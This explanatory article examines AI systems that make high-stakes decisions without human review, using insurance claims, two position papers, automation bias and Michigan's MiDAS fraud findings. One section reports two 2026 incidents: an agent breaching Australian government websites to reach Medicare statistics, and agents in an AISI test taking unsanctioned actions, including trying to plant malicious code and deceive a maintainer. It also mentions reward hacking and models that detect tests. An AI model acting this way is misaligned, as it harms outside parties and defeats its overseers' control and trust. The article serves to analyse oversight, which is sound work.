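# AI systems that make high-stakes decisions without a human: the controversy, the industry's caution, and who bears the risk

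## What it means for an AI system to decide without a human

An AI system decides without a human when its decision takes effect before any person has reviewed it. Insurers pay some claims this way, ride-hailing companies match drivers with passengers, and email providers have long filtered spam. Engineers also call this full automation, and most of it attracts little notice. People object when a wrong decision could make someone lose their health, income or liberty, or when nobody has measured how often the system errs in the job it is used for. The business that uses the system (the client) often buys it from another business (the supplier), and their contract may make the client pay for the system's mistakes if the client chose to run it without human review.

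Writers describe a person's role in relation to a "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. Some sources, including the 2020 *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, call this "over the loop". With a human out of the loop, the system decides and acts without a person reviewing the decision before it takes effect.

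The loop metaphor comes from robotics, where a sensor sends readings to a controller, the controller moves the machine, and the sensor measures the result. *Humanwashing* (2026) reproduces an early engineering drawing in which this circuit includes a human operator. A system that decides insurance claims has no such circuit, because its information comes from many sources and the outcome does not routinely return to them. Since a human has no place in the process by default, somebody has to design the reviewer's place and choose what the reviewer will see.

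A plainer test is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call the human in the loop a gate, which blocks each decision until someone opens it, and the human on the loop a switch, which lets the process run until someone flips it. They point to a well-known scale of automation on which the two are adjacent. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. If the reviewer leaves the desk, decisions at level 5 wait, while those at level 6 go ahead when the time runs out.

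### One insurance claim, followed three times

Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, a system the German insurer launched in Australia in July 2025. In its example, a storm cuts the power to a house in Adelaide for 20 hours, and the owner, Laura, claims A$250 for spoiled food. Seven AI agents (AI systems that carry out many steps by themselves, using tools such as a database) work on the claim. One plans the work and another handles data security. A coverage agent checks the policy, a weather agent confirms there was a storm, a fraud agent looks for signs of fraud, and a payout agent calculates the sum. An audit agent then sends a summary to a claims handler, who decides whether to pay. The summary arrives within five minutes of Laura submitting her claim. This arrangement is called human in the loop, meaning that the system can't pay the claim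 until a person approves it.

The handler sees a summary that an AI agent has written about the work of AI agents. Whether that is enough depends on what the summary contains. Under the Singapore guidance, the handler should get enough information to make an informed decision, such as the factors behind a recommendation and their weights. Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the knowledge, time and authority to change the system's decision. A handler who can only let the payment through or halt it has a more limited role, which *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) calls trivial monitoring. Even then, no money moves until the handler clicks to approve the payment.

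In a human-on-the-loop version of this system, the payout agent would put Laura's A$250 in a queue and send it after an hour unless a handler stopped it. (This version is hypothetical; Allianz describes no such queue.) The handler would watch a screen of pending payments, perhaps with unusual ones flagged, and might never open Laura's file. The handler could stop a wrong payment during that hour, but afterwards could only ask for the money back. How well this arrangement prevents wrong payments depends on the length of the delay and the number of claims on the screen.

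The American insurer Lemonade provides a real, though old, example of a decision with the human out of the loop. On December 23, 2016, a customer claimed for a stolen parka worth US$979. According to the company's account, which Claims Journal (2017) reported, its claims bot checked the claim against the policy, ran 18 anti-fraud algorithms, approved the claim, sent instructions to the bank and told the customer, all in three seconds. No employee saw the claim before the bot settled it, and none could have stopped it. The practice has since become routine for small claims. Lemonade said in Claims Journal's *Lemonade Embraced AI in Claims From Inception* (2025) that it handled well over half of its pet claims instantly, and Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* puts the fully automated share of its German pet claims at 49.7% in 2025.

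Allianz's employees later check samples of the German payouts. Baum and Laux would count this as a delayed form of human-on-the-loop oversight, because the staff can correct how the system treats future claims. But the check does not change claims already settled, so for those decisions the human was out of the loop.

### The label belongs to a decision

Most systems make several kinds of decisions, and a company can involve humans differently in each. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm every lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency before any driver could intervene. A buyer would learn very little from hearing the whole car described as "human in the loop", because the driver's role differs for each decision.

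Lemonade divides its claims work in a similar way. Its bot either pays a claim at once, without human review, or calls in a person. Lemonade (2021) states that it has never let AI reject a claim and never will, because AI has shown biases across different communities. The split also has an economic logic. On this account, the only errors the bot can make without human review are wrong payments, which cost the insurer money, whereas a wrong refusal would cost the customer.

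This division leaves out one decision about the customer. Lemonade says that its claim algorithms decide only whether to handle a claim automatically. No person reviews that decision, so although a person makes any refusal, the system chooses which customers face that person. A customer whom the algorithm wrongly flags has to wait, and may have to answer an investigator's questions, while a neighbour with the same loss is paid in seconds.

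Companies also use the labels loosely. Allianz's *The Top 10 Questions and Answers* describes a consistent "Human in the Loop" principle under which employees make the final decisions, but also lists fully automated payouts for German pet claims. Elsewhere, Allianz explains "human-in-the-loop oversight" as people monitoring the use of AI and being able to intervene, which is human on the loop. The company said of Project Nemo that "payout decisions are never automated". Its March 2026 account says that potential rejections of the Australian claims go to experienced handlers but does not mention approvals, so a reader cannot tell whether a person still signs off each payment. These inconsistencies need not be deceptive, but a company that says it has a human in the loop also needs to specify which decision the human approves.

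### High stakes and untested uses

A high-stakes decision is one that can seriously affect a person's life, health, liberty, income, home or legal rights, or cause very large losses. The first consideration is how severe the harm could be. The Singapore guidance contrasts a hospital's wrong diagnosis with a clothing shop's wrong recommendation.

Reversibility matters nearly as much. If Allianz wrongly refuses Laura, a later payment mostly repairs the harm, but no payment can undo an unnecessary operation. Canada's federal government grades its own automated decisions partly on this basis. In its 2024 wording, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* described the effects of the lowest grade as reversible and brief and those of the highest as irreversible and perpetual. The number of people affected also matters. Article 7 of the EU's AI Act, which the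 law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lists criteria the European Commission must weigh when considering whether to add a use to the law's high-risk list, including the intensity of the harm, whether it could affect many people, whether those people can realistically opt out, and how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome.

A use is untested when nobody has measured the system's error rate under the conditions in which it will run. Allianz says it is exploring the same kind of agents for travel delays, simple car claims and property damage. Even if the agents perform well on spoiled-food claims, their error rate on car claims remains unknown until someone checks a good number of their car-claim decisions against the right answers. A system can also be untested within a single use, for example if the company tested it in quiet weeks and then runs it on claims that arrive after a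 cyclone. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to publish an impact assessment before a system goes into production and to update it when the system's functionality or scope changes.

The Singapore guidance offers companies a matrix for choosing among the three arrangements, with the severity of harm on one axis and its probability on the other. A company can usually estimate severity in advance by thinking about what a wrong decision would do, but it cannot estimate probability that way, so it cannot place an untested use on the second axis.

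### What scale does to a small error rate

An error rate of 1% sounds low. Over 100,000 decisions it produces

100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 wrong decisions.

Claims handlers with the same error rate would also make 1,000 mistakes, so the total alone is no argument against the system. But a single system's mistakes are more likely to share a cause. If twenty handlers split 100,000 claims equally, one handler's bad habit affects at most 5,000 of them, while a flaw in the system applies to them all. Suppose the system misreads invoices from one brand of veterinary software, and 1% of customers have a vet who uses that brand. The 1,000 errors then have one cause and affect the same customers every time they claim. If the company uses the same system to review their complaints, it will probably be wrong again.

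A shared cause also makes errors easier to correct once someone finds it, because one repair fixes all 1,000 cases, but finding it is difficult. A random check of 200 claims would contain two errors on average, and about 13% of the time it would contain none (0.99^200 ≈ 0.13). Some harms cannot be seen in any single file. The Singapore guidance mentions a stock-recommendation algorithm whose advice might be reasonable for each investor but still make the whole market more volatile if enough people follow it at once.

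Human review also becomes expensive at scale. Spending five minutes on each of 100,000 claims would take more than 8,300 hours, or a year's work for over four people. Grab, a ride-hailing company in Singapore, makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute. Reviewing each for ten seconds would require more than 800 people working at all times. Grab keeps humans out of the loop for these decisions, reasoning that a poor allocation seldom endangers anyone.

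### The dispute in outline

Hardly anybody objects to Grab's choice, an unsupervised spam filter, or a shop's algorithmic grocery recommendations. The controversy is over high-stakes and untested uses. One side holds that a person must check such decisions before they take effect. A reviewer can notice cases the designers didn't foresee, hear from the person affected, and answer for the result. If the decision is irreversible, there is no second chance to do this. The other side replies that some systems already make fewer errors than people and that review adds delay, which can itself do harm. Reviewers also make errors, and many are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. In Kennesaw State University's *Is Human In The Loop AI Doomed?* (2021), Bill Franks accepts that a doctor should confirm a cancer finding before surgery but argues that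 people cannot approve every decision quickly enough in fast, high-volume systems such as driverless cars. He would rely on kill switches and monitoring of overall performance.

The value of a human check depends heavily on the system's own error rate, which nobody knows when the use is untested. Suppose reviewers catch half of the 1,000 errors in the earlier example but wrongly change 1% of the 99,000 correct decisions. They add 990 errors to the 500 they missed, so the company ends up with 1,490 errors instead of 1,000. If all errors count equally, review helps here only if reviewers spoil fewer than about one correct decision in 200. If the system were wrong 10% of the time and reviewers still caught half the errors, review would help as long as they spoiled fewer than about one in 18.

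Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is the present default, and many expected a move to a human on the loop. One of them, speaking of the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and would "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. This plan works only if someone records the system's errors while human reviewers are still there to catch them.

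## The researchers' case against fully autonomous AI

In 2025, two groups of researchers argued that nobody should build fully autonomous AI. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the more control people give up to an AI agent, the more risk they run. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden reached nearly the same conclusion in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*. Both are position papers, which gather evidence for a policy but report no new experiments. Both groups accept AI with some autonomy and object only to full autonomy, which they define differently.

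### What the two papers would forbid

Mitchell and colleagues sort AI systems into five levels by how much of a program's behaviour the AI model controls. The insurance examples below are illustrations and do not come from their paper.

| Level | What the model controls | Example in an insurer's claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing that the program does next | Writes a summary of a claim for display |
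| Router | Which of the developer's paths the program takes | Sends a claim to instant payment or to a handler |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | Looks up a policy, or orders a payment of A$250 |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next and when to stop | Gathers documents, checks the weather and pays |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes its own program to search another firm's records |

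The researchers would forbid only the last of the five levels of autonomy. At the other four, developers control what code the system can access and can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. A fully autonomous agent, which writes and runs new code, could get around such a block.

Read literally, the last row already includes many coding agents, since they write and run programs. But Mitchell and colleagues add that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent confined to a closed test environment. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers define and measure agents, still describes fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation.

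Adewumi and colleagues take their three levels from a 1990 model of intelligent control. A level 1 system achieves objectives that people set, a level 2 system also adapts to changes around it, and a level 3 system develops its own objectives. They call AI fully autonomous when it is at level 3 and lacks "responsible human oversight". They let developers and others involved decide what responsible oversight means for each use, so a company could comply with very little, such as a monthly report.

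Neither prohibition covers full automation in the ordinary sense of deciding without human review. A government program might sort pension applications into "grant" and "refuse" and send the letters by itself. It would be a router on one scale and at level 1 on the other, so both bans would permit it, although someone wrongly refused could lose their home. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, which fits this case better because even a very simple program can act without review.

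The reasons in the two papers apply more widely than the bans. Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and drew from them 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They judged how greater autonomy affects each one. In their analysis, safety, security and privacy get steadily worse as autonomy rises, while efficiency and assistance bring both benefits and risks. These are reasoned judgements, not measurements, so they support the claim that risk tends to rise with autonomy but don't show by how much.

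Adewumi and colleagues give 12 arguments of varying quality. Several concern models that pursue something other than what their developers intended. For example, a model may exploit a flaw in how its training rewards it (reward hacking), or omit what influenced it when it explains its reasoning. Others concern bias, cyberattacks, job losses and users who trust AI blindly. The weakest is a count of AI incidents in the media, which stayed below 100 for just over seven years and then passed 600 after February 2023. ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, so AI use and press interest were both growing quickly, and the count doesn't show whether AI had become more dangerous per use.

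### The argument, step by step

A general argument against unreviewed decisions underlies much of this, and it applies to the pension program as well as to an advanced agent. It has four steps:

1. Nobody can list in advance the errors a system will make in new situations.
2. Tests cover only the situations that the testers foresaw.
3. An error that nobody checks takes effect at once and may repeat.
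4. Nobody is in a position to notice the error or answer for it.

Good evidence supports the claim about listing errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, finds that even developers often cannot predict specific failures or show that they will not occur. For example, an image classifier may fail because the background lighting changed. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent's actions may each look safe but combine into something harmful.

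But people also make errors that nobody can list in advance. A hospital can't predict a new surgeon's mistakes, so it looks at the surgeon's record. A client buying an AI system can do the same if someone has measured how often the system errs and how serious the errors are. This step of the argument is therefore strongest when the system hasn't been tested for the intended use.

Rare errors are harder to measure. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* randomly chosen test cases, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 perfect cases, the rate could still be 0.3%, or 300 wrong decisions in 100,000. To show that the system errs less than once in 100,000 decisions, testers would need about 300,000 cases without a mistake.

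Good testing answers much, but not all, of the objection that tests cover only what was foreseen. A company can run a new system alongside its staff on real cases without acting on the output, and those cases will include some that nobody foresaw. They won't include conditions that have yet to arise, such as a new kind of fraud. Artificial tests are a poorer guide. Bengio and colleagues note that leading models can pass medical exams, but they also cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. They also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a bigger test of the same kind will not reveal the problem.

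The step about errors taking effect holds however well a company has tested the system, because it follows from the absence of review. How much it matters depends on whether someone can undo the error. Agents add a further difficulty, since they work through many steps. If each of 20 steps goes right 99% of the time, and the agent never recovers from a mistake, the chance that the whole task goes right is

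0.99^20 ≈ 0.82,

so nearly one task in five fails. Still, approval by a person is only one remedy. A company can delay payments, cap their size, or run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can affect outside. It can also withhold the power to act. Mitchell and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that technology companies were refraining from releasing agents that could make purchases by themselves, because an agent with access to a bank account could drain it.

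Testing also does little for the last step. A woman whose pension application is refused may not know that a program made the decision or that it refused hundreds of others for the same bad reason. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* reports a concern among scholars that accountability becomes harder to trace when AI acts autonomously. The law can still hold a business responsible for decisions that none of its employees saw, but there will have been no person who knew the case at the time and could have decided otherwise.

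A client that has measured its system's error rate can therefore answer most of the first half of the argument. It still needs a way to catch and reverse individual errors, and someone responsible for doing so.

### How reliable a system has to be

Human factors researchers study how people work with machines. By 2019 a growing number of them had concluded, somewhat reluctantly, that organisations should not use algorithmic tools for high-stakes or safety-critical decisions unless the tool is significantly better than a human at that kind of decision. They allow exceptions in special circumstances and with great care.

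A tool that is nearly as good as a human still needs someone to catch its remaining mistakes, and people monitor good systems badly. Supervisors stay alert when a machine is plainly unreliable, but once it is right almost every time, they start to assume it is always right and turn to other work. Decades of research on pilots, ships' crews, drivers and plant operators support this. The effect appears in experts as well as novices, and training does little to prevent it.

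An invented example shows how the better machine can do more harm. Two systems each make 10,000 decisions. The poor one is wrong 10% of the time and makes 1,000 errors, but its wary reviewer catches 95% of them, which leaves 50. The good one is wrong only 1% of the time and makes 100 errors. Its reviewer has come to trust it and catches 20%, which leaves 80. The good system has a tenth of the errors and produces more uncorrected ones. (The example ignores correct decisions that the reviewers spoil.)

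The result depends on how much the reviewer's attention drops. The good system would let fewer errors through if its reviewer still caught more than half of them. It would also do so with no reviewer if its error rate were below 0.5%, since it would then make fewer than 50 errors. The danger therefore lies with systems that are good enough for people to check them less carefully but still make enough errors for checking to matter.

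Bengio and colleagues describe more recent evidence from AI. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6% after several months of working with it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) discusses the position of people who oversee agents.

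The threshold allows full automation in some cases, unlike a rule that a person must approve everything. Its proponents suggest dividing a large decision into parts. At a border, for example, a machine can check passports while officers handle customs and look for drugs. If the machine is much better than people at its part, the officers should not intervene in it, because they would add errors. The proponents would sometimes allow a visibly imperfect tool to assist a human decision-maker if it draws on data that people can't process themselves.

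Applying the threshold requires testing the system and competent people on the same kind of case, which rules out untested uses. Average accuracy isn't enough, because a system could outperform human officers overall and still fail the threshold for some groups. Adewumi and colleagues cite research that found severe differences by race and gender in the accuracy of commercial facial recognition.

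### Why human review is often impractical

The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned to establish what scientists know about advanced AI, assesses safeguards, including human review, but makes no specific policy recommendations. In it, Bengio and colleagues call human oversight essential in some safety-critical applications. They say that designing systems to work with people matters in areas where wrong decisions can cause significant harm, such as finance, healthcare and policing.

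They also write that having a human in the loop is "often impractical". Some decisions come too fast for a person to review, as in a chat service with millions of users. People also have their own biases and make their own errors, which can compound the system's, and they are prone to automation bias.

Speed is a different problem from error and misplaced trust. It matters when there are too many decisions for people to review, and it is worst where most of the individual decisions matter little. Many high-stakes decisions, such as whether to go ahead with a scheduled operation, leave time for review, and the objection is really to the cost of reviewing them. Error and misplaced trust are harder to deal with because they also affect slow, serious decisions, and hiring more reviewers doesn't help much if they all trust the system's output.

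Bengio and colleagues also offer no technical replacement for the human reviewer. They report that training methods and outside tools make failures less likely, but that no combination of methods ensures the high reliability that critical domains require. A company running such a system in early 2026 therefore had to choose whether to let it act alone or have a person review its decisions, though both the system and the reviewer could make mistakes.

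*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It proposes that companies instead choose fixed points at which a person decides, based on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Between those points, people can monitor the agent or review its work in batches, with help from other AI systems. If the agent proves reliable, the company can relax the approval requirements, so that the agent's autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

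In a claims office, an agent might collect documents freely, pay small sums subject to later checks, and need a handler's approval before refusing a claim. The company would have to tighten the rules again whenever the supplier replaced the underlying model, because the agent's track record was based on the old one.

### Two incidents from 2026

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to unpublished statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the agent used an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating, and it breached several government websites while searching for answers. OpenAI says the agent accessed no personal health records or sensitive data. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry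 in Sydney on October 6. He called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated".

The company learnt of the access only in August, while reviewing its training incidents after its agents had hacked Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on September 10, twelve weeks after the agent reached the files, by email to a publicly listed address.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a more serious incident in July. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), staff ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. They gave the agents live internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software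 project and deceive its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in what works out to 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These figures don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and the runs were not independent, because later agents found and used things that an earlier one had left online. AISI also tested versions of the models that the public can't buy.

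The software developer Simon Willison was not at all surprised that the agents attacked real targets, given the open internet access and the missing filters. AISI accepts that its setup made the behaviour possible, and that in some runs faulty instructions led agents to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits. But agents also went outside the task in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI says it did not anticipate how far they would go, and it can't yet tell when the agents understood that their targets were real.

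The two incidents are mainly evidence about foresight and supervision. A hospital or insurer can't use them to estimate how often its own system will be wrong, because neither involved a decision about anyone's benefits, treatment or liberty. AISI's staff specialise in what advanced models might do. They had judged open internet access acceptable with earlier models and, by their own account, did not reconsider this quickly enough as the models improved. A setup that had been safe enough with the earlier models was in effect untested with the newer ones.

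The incidents also show what a person can add. The software maintainer was a human in the loop, with the knowledge and authority to reject the code. Nobody had to approve the agent's access to the Medicare statistics, and OpenAI took weeks to find out about it. AISI contained its own incident within about an hour of discovering it, although by then the activity had gone on for up to three days. It warns that several attempts nearly succeeded and that only human vigilance stopped them. Limits on access would have helped in both incidents. An agent that settles claims needs claims records and a payment system, but it seldom needs unrestricted internet access.

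### Catastrophe is a separate question

Adewumi and colleagues' first argument is that an AI system could threaten humanity's existence if it replaced the goal it was given with a harmful one. This argument depends on forecasts about future systems, and experts disagree sharply about those forecasts.

Bengio and colleagues discuss reliability separately from loss of control. Reliability problems such as fabricated facts, faulty code and bad medical advice already happen. Loss of control refers to scenarios in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others take seriously the possibility of human extinction. In February 2026, before the two incidents, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss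 of control. AISI has since written that its incident was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. The incident makes the forecasts harder to dismiss, but it was an attempted deception that one maintainer stopped, which is far from an irreversible loss of control.

The argument against unreviewed decisions does not depend on AI threatening humanity. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control to systems far less capable than any superintelligence, even if the AI gains no control itself. For example, a pension office has lost control of its pensions if it wants to pay everyone who qualifies but its program wrongly refuses thousands of them without anyone noticing.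 People can object to that program whatever they believe about catastrophe, and expecting one is not enough to show that a clerk should approve a well-tested program's decisions.

### What a ban would give up

The main reply to the researchers is that a ban would lead to avoidable deaths, financial losses or unfair treatment wherever machines decide better than people. Suppose staff decide 5% of cases wrongly and a tested system decides 2% wrongly. Over 100,000 cases, leaving the decisions to staff would produce 3,000 more errors. The people harmed by those errors are harder to identify than those the system would have wronged, but the harm is just as real. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that autonomy can have benefits, noting that robots can dispose of bombs without endangering anyone and that tiredness and hunger do not affect how a machine treats people.

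Adewumi and colleagues consider a version of this reply, that removing people from the process would speed up progress. They answer that it would make people redundant and reduce their sense of value and their autonomy. This is a reason to worry about workers, but it doesn't address the harm to a patient who would have had a correct diagnosis from the machine. Their responses to claims about safety are stronger. Some people trust developers' safety measures or hope to build AI that is friendly from the start, but Adewumi and colleagues reply that models trained with these methods have still deceived people and exploited flaws in their training. They also dispute the claim that a truly autonomous AI would be ethical, pointing out that autonomous humans often behave unethically.

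Mitchell and colleagues' position is easier to defend because their ban is narrow. They would allow a program that reads scans, because it does not write and run its own code. They say they find no clear benefit in fully autonomous agents, although in their own analysis assistance increases with each level of autonomy. Supporters of full autonomy hope that such systems would offset human irrationality or help solve problems such as climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even an AI with those abilities should leave people some control.

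The reply about lost benefits is therefore strongest against a rule that a person must permanently approve every high-stakes decision, which neither paper quite proposes. It is weaker against a rule for untested uses, because nobody can say that a ban gives up 3,000 correct decisions when nobody has measured the system or the staff. The drawback in that case is delay, which can be serious if the system later turns out to be better.

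Giving systems more autonomy as they prove reliable would limit that delay, but people tend to monitor nearly reliable machines less carefully. A company would relax its checks as the system improved, and its reviewers would be least attentive when the company was deciding whether it still needed them. A low number of reported errors might then mean either that the system was making few errors or that the reviewers were missing them. The company can find out which by adding cases with known mistakes to the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch.

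## Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people guilty of benefit fraud, often without an employee reviewing the finding. The agency later reversed most of these findings.

The agency turned to automation under pressure. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), the state's Auditor General found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for over three years. A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, advised the agency to change a culture in which employees hesitated to find fraud because they thought such findings were too punitive. The software company FAST Enterprises then configured a system that could flag a claimant, decide the case and collect the money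 without the informal check that employees' reluctance had provided.

MiDAS followed "logic trees", chains of if-then rules that the agency supplied, and was not a learning system. In *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* (2020), Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". When FAST and CSG pointed out that it used no AI, he replied that they had missed the point, because the claimants were complaining about the rigid application of rules. The case still bears on AI, because if nobody reviews a decision before it takes effect, the person affected is in much the same position whether a rule or a trained model produced it. One advantage of the rules was that people could read them. The agency's head of policy, a lawyer, testified that he had recommended against the fraud logic trees and that nobody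 acted on his advice.

### How MiDAS found fraud

Under Michigan law, fraud required an overpayment caused by an intentional misrepresentation. In the court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* (2020), Lawson described how MiDAS handled both elements.

MiDAS compared the benefits a person had received with the wages employers reported, going back as far as six years. Employers reported wages by quarter, but eligibility depended on individual weeks. The agency asked employers for weekly figures, but if an employer didn't supply them, MiDAS divided the quarter's wages equally among its 13 weeks, a practice called income spreading. A person who was out of work in January and earned $1,300 in March would seem to have earned $100 every week, including the weeks in January when she was rightly claiming benefits. One claimant, Khadija Cole, received a notice that she had earned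 $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks.

When the records conflicted, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud". It asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, and then why they believed they were entitled to benefits, with eight possible answers to the second question. Three of those answers led to a finding of fraud, even if the person had answered "no" to the question about intent. One was "I needed the money", and the other two stated that someone else had filed or certified the claim.

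Many people never saw the form. If a claimant had chosen electronic contact, MiDAS posted it to an online account and sent a generic email that mentioned neither fraud nor eligibility. Otherwise, MiDAS mailed it to the last postal address on file. The agency did not check whether these addresses still worked, although many of the people had stopped claiming benefits long before and had little reason to look out for its messages.

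If a claimant did not answer within 10 days, or 14 for people who used the post, MiDAS determined that the claimant had deliberately lied. The U.S. Department of Labor found that these missing answers accounted for most of the intentional-misrepresentation cases it reviewed.

MiDAS then sent two notices with the same title, neither of which mentioned the other, and a bill. The claimant had to repay the benefits and a penalty of four times that amount, or twice if the sum was under $500 and it was a first finding. Interest ran at 1% a month. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first named plaintiff in the main federal lawsuit, was charged

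$7,095 + (4 × $7,095) = $35,475.

Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS could intercept their tax refunds, and the agency could take money from their wages. The notices gave a phone number, but over 90% of calls to it went unanswered, according to an audit cited by a dissenting judge in a later appeal (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, FindLaw).

### Employees in the process

MiDAS made many of these decisions without a human, but employees took part in others. They could carry out any stage except generating the questionnaire. The case log showed either an employee's name or the word "batch", which meant that MiDAS had acted by itself. An employee typed in answers that Hyon Pak had given on paper two years earlier, and about four hours later MiDAS closed his case, which the log recorded as "batch". An official who later examined his file testified that she saw no evidence of automatic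 adjudication.

Michelle Davison's case had much more human involvement. Employees' names appear beside all but one of the relevant entries, and an examiner swore that he had decided the case and that his manager had approved it. But the agency had sent the questionnaire to an address where Davison says she probably no longer lived. A later notice to that address came back undeliverable. She then gave the agency the address of a homeless shelter, but the agency never sent the questionnaire again. In January 2015 it found her guilty of fraud. She won a late appeal in 2017.

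On paper, Davison's case had a human in the loop. In practice, employees who decided fraud cases used the same logic trees as the computer, and those trees required a finding of fraud when a claimant didn't reply. An examiner may have been careful and still reached the same result. (Reviewers can also accept a wrong output through automation bias, but the rule alone was enough to produce this one.)

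### What the state's review found

Claimants sued state officials in April 2015, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off automatic fraud decisions that August. In November the Department of Labor reported that the agency had violated federal law, including by finding intent without staff intervention and by using estimated wages to establish some overpayments. The agency eventually reviewed every fraud finding from the period and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

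| How the original finding was made | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The review excluded another 4,955 findings that claimants had already appealed. Some sources cite a figure of 93%, which comes from an earlier check of 22,427 computer-made findings, but the dissenting judge noted that people had since questioned that figure. The completed review covered nearly twice as many computer-made findings.

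The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so these results don't show that human involvement halved the error rate. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the cases with staff involvement as ones that also included contact with the claimant. People who never answered the agency's questions, or never knew about them, were more likely to have their cases decided by the computer.

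The reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a failure to respond, whatever the person had actually done. That was reasonable, since silence does not prove intent, but a reversal means only that the agency lacked grounds for its finding. Some of those people may have committed fraud. The agency said that in most reversals the person had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud.

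It is also unclear which cases the computer decided alone. In the table, 64% of the findings are in that group, but the district court recorded an agency estimate that only about 14.8% had potentially resulted from "auto-adjudication". The claimants used that term for any case that went through the logic trees, while the suppliers argued that it didn't cover cases in which an examiner was involved. The number of people is also uncertain. The court's figure was 67,740 individuals, and the agency's was 49,910. The court's figure probably counts cases rather than people, because the reviewed and appealed cases add up to 67,739.

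### Missing checks and faulty rules

A better human check would have prevented some of the errors, but others came from the rules themselves. The best evidence for separating them is the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim account of cases in which employees had been involved. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, for the following reasons:

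- Income spreading accounted for 72% of the reversals, or about 4,950 cases.
- In 15%, the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information.
- In 7.5%, relevant information had arrived after the original decision.
- In 5%, there had been no overpayment at all.
- In the remaining 0.5%, the state's hearing system had sent the case back.

An employee who follows the income-spreading rule will confirm its errors. A quarterly total doesn't show which weeks a person worked, so the employee has to obtain weekly records or refuse to find fraud. The reviewers reversed these cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which many employers were slow to do. Some of the 4,950 findings may therefore have been correct but impossible to support.

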